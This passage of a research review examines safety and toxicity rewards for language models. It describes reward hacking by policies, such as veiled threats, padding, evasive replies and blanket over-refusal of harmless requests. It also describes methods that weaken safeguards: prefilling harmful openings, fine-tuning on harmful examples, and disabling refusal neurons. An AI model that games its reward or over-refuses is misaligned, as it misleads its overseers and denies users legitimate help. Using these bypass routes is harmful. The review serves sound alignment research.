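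Gates also have drawbacks. Above the threshold, differences in safety no longer affect the reward. If the gate were at 0.65, both responses would pass, and under the counselling formula with equal quality, B would receive 46% more reward than A. Near the threshold, small classifier errors can decide whether a response passes. If those errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, a response with a true safety of 0.82 would fail a gate at 0.8 about a third of the time. A gate would also withhold all reward from harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. A GRPO group in which every response fails gives no training signal, whereas a weighted sum would still favour the least harmful response.

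These drawbacks suggest using a weighted sum while unsafe responses are common and a gate once they are rare, but none of these experiments tests such a schedule. *Text Detoxification* comes close to showing the difference between the two rules, because it trains on a sum but evaluates with a product, which is zero for any rewrite judged toxic. During training, a toxic rewrite could therefore still be rewarded for similarity.

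In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the gate only to the consistency term. They found that safety-trained reasoning models often relied on the chat template, the formatting around a user's message, and became less safe without it. Their extra loss trains the model to give the same response when it cannot attend to the template, but only if the response's safety score exceeds a threshold. This keeps the model from learning to repeat unsafe responses. The loss sums token log-probabilities, so unlike most consistency scores it gives a separate signal at each token, although the gate still depends on the whole response. The full method reduced the drop in safety without the template by up to 72%, but this figure does not isolate the gate's effect because the method also adds harmless training prompts that contain alarming words.

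None of these rules prevents evasive responses if consistency means agreement among responses. "I would rather not comment" might score 0.99 for both safety and agreement, and would then beat both A and B under every rule in the table. One way to make evasion less rewarding is to add a measure of usefulness, such as similarity to a real counsellor's response.

### Consistency scores and coherence

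Entailment is the only one of the four kinds of consistency that logically rules out some form of incoherence. A source that does not contradict itself cannot entail two sentences that contradict each other. But it can entail every sentence in a text even if the sentences are out of order or half of them are irrelevant to the question.

The other scores offer less protection. A policy can achieve perfect agreement by repeating the same self-contradictory response to every paraphrase. A rewrite can keep a contradiction from the original, and a response can carry out its plan in one sentence and undermine it in the next, although a careful judge might notice.

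Most of the experiments also used texts too short to test coherence. The XSum summaries and most of the detoxified texts were single sentences, and the long answers in the paraphrase experiment had at most 64 tokens during training. Roit and colleagues' raters found 99.0% of summaries comprehensible with imitation and 98.7% with the weakly penalised entailment reward. The reward did not make the summaries harder to understand, but there was almost no room for improvement.

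Human ratings support the narrower conclusions that an entailment reward made summaries more faithful to their articles and that a plan-consistency reward made counselling responses match their stated plans. The evidence from detoxified rewrites and from agreement among responses consists of automatic scores. The scorer used for evaluation often differed from the one used for the reward, but both can give higher scores to safe generalities or to text close to the original.

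The experiments do not establish whether a consistency reward makes detoxified text more coherent. *Text Detoxification* reports no run without the similarity term, so its results do not show what that term contributed. A direct test would train two policies with the same toxicity reward, add a consistency term to only one, and have people mark contradictions and irrelevant passages in responses several paragraphs long.

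## Studies of reward hacking against toxicity and safety classifiers

A toxicity classifier is most accurate on text that resembles its training data, but optimisation moves the policy towards any text that gets a low toxicity score. Some of this text is harmless, and some is toxic text that the classifier misclassifies.

Such mistakes can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of the reference model's replies are veiled threats with a toxicity score of 0.05, and the rest are harmless replies with a score of 0.25. Under the optimal policy, threats make up 7% of replies at β = 0.1, 36% at β = 0.05 and more than 99% at β = 0.02. Average measured toxicity falls from 0.25 under the reference model to 0.05 at β = 0.02, even though almost all the replies are then threats.

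*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) lists two common explanations for reward hacking. The policy may produce text outside the reward model's training data, or the reward model may have learned a spurious correlation, such as treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. A policy can exploit such a correlation even in ordinary sentences.

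| Way to lower the toxicity score | Why it can work | Evidence from trained or steered models |
|---|---|---|
| repetition or nonsense | it contains no abuse | observed in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty |
| bland or off-topic text | it gives the classifier nothing to object to | observed by human raters, with other detoxification methods |
| blanket refusal | a refusal contains no harmful content | observed in reinforcement learning and in supervised fine-tuning |
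| avoiding identity groups and dialects | classifiers overrate the toxicity of such text | observed with other detoxification methods, plausible in reinforcement learning |
| harmless padding | abuse becomes a smaller part of the text or falls beyond the classifier's input limit | plausible |
| veiled hostility | classifiers often miss it | plausible |

The last two rest on known classifier errors. These errors create an opportunity, but they do not prove that policies learn to use it.

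### Over-optimisation curves

The first careful measurements of this effect came from general instruction following, not detoxification. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a true reward they could measure many thousands of times, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

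They optimised the policy with PPO, without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

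PPO: R = d × (α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. PPO's gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 20 and return to its starting level at 148. With best-of-n sampling, the gains disappear at four times the KL divergence at the peak.

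Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy did not exploit the reward more in this experiment, since its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same size.

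Part of that gap comes from selection on noise. If the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and an independent error, both normally distributed, the share of an apparent gain that is real equals the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the proxy score. With standard deviations of 0.10 for the gold score and 0.05 for the error, that share is 80%. Such noise inflates apparent gains but cannot make the gold score fall, so the fall after the peak must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy moves into unfamiliar text.

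*Over-optimisation* can mean that a proxy reward exaggerates a real improvement or that optimising it reduces the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only for the stage at which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. By this definition, a policy is not yet over-optimised when a classifier exaggerates a real reduction in toxicity.

The gold model only stands in for people, and it had the same type of architecture as the proxies, so the experiment could not detect errors that all these models share but a human reader would notice. The position of the peak also depends on the reward model and the optimisation method, so these curves do not show how far a policy can safely be optimised against a toxicity classifier.

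DPO has no separate reward model, but it produces similar curves. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and measured how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

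Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak constraint performed best 25% of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gemma 2 2B showed similar trends on the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs of Anthropic-HH.

In DPO, a classifier's errors on newly generated text cannot cause the decline in summary quality, because training never scores such text. Rafailov and colleagues point instead to the loss, which leaves the policy underdetermined because many policies fit the preference pairs equally well but differ on everything else. The training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline. Among models of the same size, the accuracy with which a policy's implicit reward ranked the preference pairs had no visible relation to the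 quality of its summaries.

A penalty on length did not prevent the decline either, although DPO often exploits length. Smaller models relied on length more than larger ones did, and the researchers suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features. In preference pairs labelled by a toxicity classifier, the simplest feature might be a swear word or the name of a minority group.

### Human ratings of detoxified text

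In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared classifier scores with human ratings. They detoxified a model with 1.4 billion parameters in three ways: removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its output with a BERT classifier, and using PPLM, which adjusts a model's internal activations during generation to lower predicted toxicity. All three methods use a classifier to control what the model writes, though none is reinforcement learning.

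| Method | Toxic prompts with at least one toxic sample in 25 | Harmless prompts with at least one toxic sample in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 44% |
| strictest filtering of training data | 41% | 17% |
| output filter | 31% | 5% |
| all three methods | 8% | 1% |

The toxicity scores came from Perspective. In the human evaluation, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their ratings also showed lower average toxicity and put the methods in nearly the same order as Perspective did, so the improvement was real.

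Raters and the classifier disagreed about texts that still scored high after strong detoxification, which raters often found harmless. This is expected when toxic text becomes rare. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If only 0.5% are toxic, the figure falls to 18%, although the classifier is unchanged. Further training against its score would then mostly remove harmless text. Some false alarms also occurred because the test cut continuations after 20 tokens, which can shorten a harmless word to a vulgar one.

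Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured this harm directly in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: further training on harmless text, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. To isolate the effect of dialect, they used harmless tweets in African-American English and equivalent versions in White-aligned English.

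PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. Before detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With GeDi, this ratio grew as detoxification got stronger, reaching almost 400 at the strongest setting. A safety team that looked only at toxicity scores could mistake that setting for the best one.

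Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods produced less toxic text than GPT-2. But more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt, and all the methods except further training produced less fluent text. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English, and every detoxified model tended to change the subject after them.

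"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" (Xu et al., 2021) found that four detoxification methods made language models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. The paper traces this to the toxicity labels that all four methods depend on, which are biased against both kinds of text. A reinforcement learning reward based on the same labels would also encourage a model to avoid such text, although Xu and colleagues did not test this.

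### Correcting the bias in the reward

Faal and colleagues tried to remove this incentive before training the policy. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, uses a BERT classifier that learns six tasks at once: detecting toxicity, identifying its type (such as a threat or an insult), and recognising mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. The tasks share most of the network. This design is meant to teach the classifier the difference between mentioning a group and insulting it.

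The six-task classifier detected toxicity better than one trained on toxicity alone, with an F1 score of 0.89 against 0.77. These overall scores do not show whether it wrongly flagged text about minorities as toxic less often.

The researchers then used the classifier as the reward for GPT-2 and tested the policy on openings of Wikipedia sentences about different groups. They used Perspective to score 20 continuations of each opening.

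| Subject of the prompt | Prompts with a toxic sample, before | Prompts with a toxic sample, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| religion | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and the gap between prompts about African Americans and European Americans disappeared. Perplexity changed little except for religion, where it rose by a third.

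These results are encouraging but do not show that the correction worked. Faal and colleagues did not train a policy on the uncorrected reward, so the same improvement might have occurred without the extra tasks. A policy that avoided saying anything about a group would also get low toxicity scores. Several of the paper's five sample continuations may be examples of this, since they turn to bland subjects such as a film studio, a team's budget or the growth of a company. Five samples are too few to tell, and the paper reports no human ratings of whether the policy still writes about these groups in a relevant and natural way.

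Reward models based on newer language models have similar biases. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. They found that the models systematically undervalued references to identity groups, and suggest that harmlessness training may be the cause. They did not train a policy on these rewards, so the audit shows only that the incentive to avoid mentioning such groups still exists.

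### Refusal as an exploit

A simple way for a policy to satisfy a safety judge is to refuse requests. *DeShortcut-Align*, by Liu and colleagues, tracked this behaviour during GRPO training of reasoning models. In the first 40 steps, the safety reward and refusals of harmless requests both rose quickly. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward was already close to its maximum, but over-refusal kept rising. After about 100 steps, the reward was almost constant and the training signal nearly disappeared, which left little pressure to correct the over-refusal.

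The table shows the results after training. Llama Guard assessed the responses to harmful requests. The full method adds the harmless prompts with alarming words and the loss that discourages reliance on the chat template.

| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GRPO with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | safe responses to harmful requests | 46.4% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
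| | refusals of harmless requests | 1.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | safe responses to harmful requests | 60.9% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| | refusals of harmless requests | 3.0% | 42.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | safe responses to harmful requests | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| | refusals of harmless requests | 12.3% | 34.0% | 18.7% |

The 7B model trained with ordinary GRPO appears almost perfectly safe, but it refuses three quarters of the harmless requests in test sets designed to look risky. It would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests.

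The judge correctly scored refusals as safe responses to harmful requests, but the reward was incomplete. If training uses only harmful prompts, a model is never penalised for refusing everything, and recognising an alarming word is easier than working out what the user wants. Supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, which has no reward to exploit, also raised over-refusal in the 7B model to 48.7%. Reward hacking can therefore explain only part of the over-refusal, and the choice of prompts matters for any training method.

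### DeepSeek-R1's safety reward

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one developer handled these risks at scale. The developer trained DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, with GRPO on two kinds of reward. Fixed rules check answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems, while learned reward models score responses to other requests for helpfulness and harmlessness.

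The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scores each response separately, including both the reasoning and the final answer, because harmful content can appear in either. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, so that its reward interferes less with the reasoning.

Two features of this design could allow reward hacking. First, each general prompt belongs to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and responses to it receive only that set's reward. An unnecessary refusal on a safety prompt therefore loses no helpfulness reward, although the helpfulness prompts should discourage refusing everything. Second, the reward models were trained on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, but the policy could write up to 32,768 tokens in the first stage of reinforcement learning, and the second stage kept most of the first stage's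 settings. The safety model may therefore have been unreliable on the longest responses.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. They still needed them for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they limited how long the policy trained on them. The preference-based rewards applied only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers report that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking, and describe building reliable rewards for tasks such as writing as an open problem.

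They rate the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when a separate risk-control system is active. The assessment covers the whole system, so it does not show what the safety reward contributed or whether the policy exploited it.

### Evidence for the safeguards

There is clear evidence that the KL penalty helps, but it also has clear limits. When Faal and colleagues removed it, all five of their sample continuations broke down, and one repeated "the relationship with" up to the length limit. The penalty in their main experiment was loose, with a target divergence of 18 nats over at most 20 tokens. This means that the policy's responses were typically e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times as likely under the policy as under the original model. Even so, the penalty kept the text mostly readable.

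However, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty to slow it. The penalty worked like early stopping, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at the same divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The two findings are compatible, because a penalty can keep the policy from moving so far that its text collapses without improving the text it writes within the allowed range.

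DeepSeek-R1 used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 in the first stage and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by about 22,000 at the optimum. This penalty gives little protection against hacking of a learned reward, so the limit on training steps probably mattered more.

Early stopping works only if developers know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak using the gold score, but a developer has only the proxy score, which keeps rising. Liu and colleagues' training measurements also show that different faults peak at different times. Stopping near step 40 would have limited over-refusal, but the models' safety still depended heavily on the chat template at that point.

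Clamping limits how extreme a training signal can become. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a red-teaming study, reports that limiting preference probabilities while training a reward model made a policy's text about 15% more coherent, according to an automated judge. A developer could also clamp a toxicity score directly, for example by counting every score below 0.10 as 0.10. The policy would then gain nothing by lowering a score from 0.08 to 0.02, a range in which most differences may be noise. But clamping does not correct a classifier that ranks two texts in the wrong order. In the example of the veiled threats, the threats would score 0.10 after clamping and the harmless replies 0.25, so at β = 0.1 training would still multiply the odds of a threat by 4.5, compared with 7.4 without the clamp.

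A reward could also combine several classifiers, such as by using the highest of their toxicity scores. If two classifiers each missed 10% of veiled threats and their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%. If they missed the same threats, the second would add nothing. In the audit by Christian and colleagues, reward models with similar training differed widely in how they ranked tokens, so combining them could cancel some errors, but probably not the bias against identity groups, which they shared. Taking the highest score would also accumulate false alarms from every classifier. None of these studies trained a policy against several classifiers, so the benefit is untested.

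A held-out judge, which is not used in training, can detect reward hacking even if it cannot prevent it. Welbl and colleagues filtered a model's output with a BERT classifier and measured the result with Perspective. Perspective's scores improved, and human ratings confirmed the improvement. But both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data, so they probably also shared many false positives. A held-out judge also loses its independence if developers keep using it to choose between training runs. This is a form of best-of-n sampling, and it favours runs that the judge mistakenly scores too well.

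Human audits have found problems that automatic scores did not reveal, including the false alarms in heavily detoxified text and the irrelevant continuations of prompts in African-American English. However, audits are expensive, and raters can disagree. For the original model in the study by Welbl and colleagues, agreement between raters was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The errors an audit can find depend on which texts people read. Welbl and colleagues oversampled texts with high toxicity scores, which is a good way to find false alarms, but veiled hostility would be among the low-scoring texts. If 1% of low-scoring responses contained it, a random sample of 300 of them would include at least one example 95% of the time, but only 26% of the time if the share were 0.1%. An audit for missed harm therefore needs large samples of low-scoring text, or prompts likely to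 provoke hostility.

Training on benign prompts has the best direct evidence of any safeguard against over-refusal. Liu and colleagues masked each word in a harmful request to find which words most affected the model's refusal. They had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing the same words, such as a question about defending a computer system, and penalised the policy for refusing them. In the 7B model, adding these prompts without the template loss reduced over-refusal from 74.3% to 28.7%. Adding only the template loss reduced it to 70.0%, so the prompts account for nearly all of the improvement.

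The choice of words in the benign prompts also matters. In supervised fine-tuning, prompts built around randomly chosen words reduced over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, but safe responses to harmful requests fell from 90.2% to 80.2%. Prompts built around the words that most affected refusals reduced over-refusal to 28.0%, and safe responses fell only to 85.9%. Even with this method, the models refused between 19% and 31% of the harmless test requests after reinforcement learning. Over-refusal is also the only exploit the prompts address, so they would not discourage veiled hostility or prevent a policy from avoiding minority dialects.

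### Whether finer rewards are easier to exploit

Scoring every sentence gives a policy more scores to exploit, most of them for unfinished text, and each scoring error can directly reward the sentence that caused it. If the rewards telescope, these errors can mislead learning but do not change which policy is best. Other sentence-level rewards do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

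However, a single score for the whole response can hide an exploit in one part of it. Suppose the reply to the neighbour has a toxicity score of 0.70 because of its insult, and the policy adds three courteous sentences that lower the score to 0.45. The reward, which is one minus the score, rises from 0.30 to 0.55, although the insult is still there.

Rewarding the drop in toxicity after each sentence would not solve this problem. The courteous sentences would earn +0.10, +0.10 and +0.05, so the policy might learn even faster to pad its replies. Scoring each sentence separately and using the worst score as the reward would make padding useless. But that rule would miss a threat spread over two sentences that each seem harmless alone, which a classifier of the whole response might recognise. The risk therefore depends at least as much on what text the classifier scores and how the scores are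 combined as on how often it scores.

The experiments do not separate these effects. Gao and colleagues used only whole-response rewards, and Rafailov and colleagues used only preferences between whole responses. Wu and colleagues compared whole-response and sentence rewards, but they used Perspective as both the reward and the evaluation metric, so they could not detect exploitation of the classifier. The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who rejected learned reward models for reasoning because of reward hacking, both those that scored final outcomes and those that scored intermediate steps, but did not report which kind failed sooner.

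A direct test would train two policies with the same classifier, one with whole-response rewards and one with sentence rewards, and have people rate samples throughout training. The policies should be compared at equal classifier scores. If people found more abuse or less relevant text in one of them, that policy would have gained more of its score from the classifier's mistakes. Comparing the policies after equal numbers of steps would be unfair, because sentence rewards can speed up learning and so bring the policy to the same errors earlier. Matching them by KL divergence would also be unreliable. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n sampling had similar gold scores at the same proxy score, despite very different KL divergences.

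## Studies of where safe behaviour sits in trained models

Two models can have the same toxicity score even if training changed one model's predictions at every position in a response and the other's only at the first few words. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare each trained model with the model it started from. Some compare the next-token distributions at each position in a text, and others compare the internal activations and weights that produce them.

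### Safety training and the first few tokens

Researchers compare a base model, which has had no safety training, with its safety-trained version by giving both the same text up to a certain position and calculating the KL divergence between their distributions for the next token. Suppose the base model begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 10% of the time, and the safety-trained version does so 99% of the time. Counting only refusal and non-refusal as outcomes, the divergence at that position is about 2.2 nats. If the models assign the same probabilities to every later token, the divergence there is zero, and training has changed only the opening.

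In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the safety-trained chat versions on harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. In both families, the two versions' next-token predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would.

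The chat models' refusals were also formulaic. Llama's began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. Llama's base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response was prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models can already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to make them start one for them to look safe.

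Conversely, Llama's chat model almost never gave a harmful response in ordinary use, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when its response already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it contained 40.

Training can bring the probability of a harmful response close to zero by making only its first token very unlikely. Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data do little to change the probabilities of later tokens. People who write example responses do not write ones that start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely samples a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

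They tested this explanation by changing the training data while keeping the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. They trained Llama's chat model further on harmless instructions and 256 dangerous requests. In half of the dangerous cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Harmful continuations after 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, and the divergence from the base model rose at later positions. The model's win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

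### A loss with a different weight for each position

Fine-tuning a chat model can undo its safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps. The model's output distribution changed most at the first few tokens of a response.

They therefore designed a loss that protects these tokens. Let ℓ_t be the log-ratio of token t between the model in training and the original chat model. The loss for one response is

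−Σ_t (2/β_t) × log σ(β_t × ℓ_t)

Like DPO, this loss uses the logistic function σ, but it has a separate term for each token and no rejected response. Each token's gradient is its ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2σ(−β_t × ℓ_t). This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the original model. A larger β_t makes it shrink sooner.

Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for each of the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has already raised a token's log-probability by 2, its weight is 0.54 at the first position, 0.04 at each of the next four and 0.90 after that. Fine-tuning can therefore change later text almost freely but soon stops changing the opening.

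| Llama's chat model after fine-tuning on | Measure | Ordinary loss | Position-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful examples | harmful responses | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| dialogue summaries | harmful responses | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| dialogue summaries | word overlap with reference summaries | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| mathematics problems | correct answers | 41.7% | 37.4% |

This is good evidence that weighting tokens by position can preserve safe behaviour. Performance fell slightly on summaries and more on mathematics, although Gemma lost no accuracy on mathematics. However, the method only protects refusals the model has already learned. It works because those refusals depend heavily on the opening of the response, and it does not extend safety training beyond that opening.

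### Why later tokens may change less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to a general property of language models that they call autoregressive consistency. Once a response has taken a direction, the model gives high probability to tokens that continue it. This keeps ordinary text on topic, but it also makes the model likely to continue a harmful answer it has begun.

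The same property can weaken training at later positions, because tokens that the base model already predicts with near certainty produce almost no update. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is easy to predict. DPO also trains on the harmful response, but the later tokens of that response are predictable from its beginning too. Lyu and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later distributions close to the base model's if every later token has a probability close to 1 and the update steps are small enough.

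The theorem's assumptions are stronger than the measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues consider this high for open-ended text and describe it as a soft version of their assumption. But at an average of 0.5, the gradient on the token's logit is still half its maximum, so predictability alone could at most roughly halve later gradients by this measure. The limit on step size also restricts how far the parameters can move in total, which builds part of the conclusion into the theorem.

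*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason why safe behaviour is concentrated in early tokens. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so parameters that affect them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. This argument applies to supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO.

### Harmful text after a safe opening

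If models tend to continue in the direction a response has taken, a safe opening would not stop them from continuing harmful text later in the response. Lyu and colleagues tested this with responses that began as refusals and then turned harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continued the harmful part in more than 75% of cases, even after many tokens of refusal.

They then trained three versions of Llama's chat model further. The first learned ordinary refusals. The second learned to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, as in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. The third learned to do so after a harmful passage anywhere in the response. For each example, the researchers tried 32 positions and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The table gives the share of harmful continuations for the longest passages tested.

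| Further training on | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage after part of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary refusals | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| recovery from harmful beginnings | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| recovery from harmful passages at any point | 21.2% | 5.9% |

Training on harmful beginnings also helped the model recover from harmful passages later in the response, but much less than training on harmful passages throughout the response did. Recovery became less reliable as the passages got longer. The model trained on harmful beginnings continued harmfully in only 3.8% of cases when the beginning was 25 tokens long. Its training examples contained 50 harmful tokens, so it may have learned little about longer passages.

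Models that fail in these ways may still distinguish harmful from harmless text internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states partway through harmful responses by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. At that marker, a linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless responses, and the separation became clearer as the response got longer. The states at the generated words gave a much weaker signal. The information needed to stop was therefore available late in a response, but ordinary generation made little use of it.

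### Toxic features inside the network after DPO

Other researchers have looked inside models trained to avoid toxic language. A transformer, the usual type of language model, represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates. Much of the update comes from neurons, each of which has a fixed vector and an activation that depends on the text. The layer multiplies each neuron's vector by its activation and adds the result to the hidden state, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

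Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic comments from the hidden states of GPT-2 medium, with 94% accuracy. They then found the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe, many of which promote swear words and insults.

Next, they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the vectors of the toxic neurons were nearly identical before and after training, but these neurons activated less. Small changes spread over many earlier neurons had shifted the hidden state away from the region that triggers the toxic ones.

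Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic features without removing them. Before training, the most probable word after "You are such a piece of" was a vulgar one. After training, the most probable word was "work", but the vulgar word still ranked third. Editing seven neurons, without retraining, raised the toxicity score back to 0.458.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, asked how much of the reduction in toxicity came from lower activations in toxic neurons. In four models before DPO training, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO and left everything else unchanged. They measured toxicity with Detoxify.

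| Model | Untrained | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All neurons that became less toxic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the rest came from tiny shifts in a very large number of neurons. Neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity became less active, and those whose vectors point away from it became more active. Yang and colleagues divide each kind by whether its activation was positive or negative before training. The resulting four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, just over half of all neurons. Changing all four groups matched or beat DPO in most of the models,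 which is not surprising because it left out the neurons that DPO had made more toxic.

The two studies agree that DPO makes small, widespread changes and leaves the toxic vectors in place, but they differ about how those changes work. Lee and colleagues argue that the changes mainly keep a few toxic neurons inactive, while Yang and colleagues argue that they mostly reduce toxicity directly. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement, because Lee and colleagues studied only GPT-2 medium, where the toxic neurons turned out to matter most.

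Both analyses depend on a probe that represents toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried several directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could count as toxic under one direction and anti-toxic under another. Both studies trained their probes on Jigsaw's comments, and the probes mostly pick out swear words, so they may miss whatever produces veiled hostility. Neither study trained a model with token-level rewards or weights, so the results do not show whether doing so would have removed the features.

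### Fragility and overfitting

Refusals can depend on a small part of a network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites studies in which disabling a few thousand neurons, or a single direction in the activations, largely stopped chat models from refusing and left their general abilities almost unaffected. This is compatible with the finding that DPO spreads its changes widely, because a behaviour can involve the whole network and still fail when one part is disabled.

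The method gradually switches off the neurons that refusals depend on during preference optimisation, so other parts of the network have to take over. In tests on four models, refusals became much harder to disable, even when the researchers removed three times as many neurons as before. The gain came from restricting which neurons the model could rely on and did not require a finer-grained reward.

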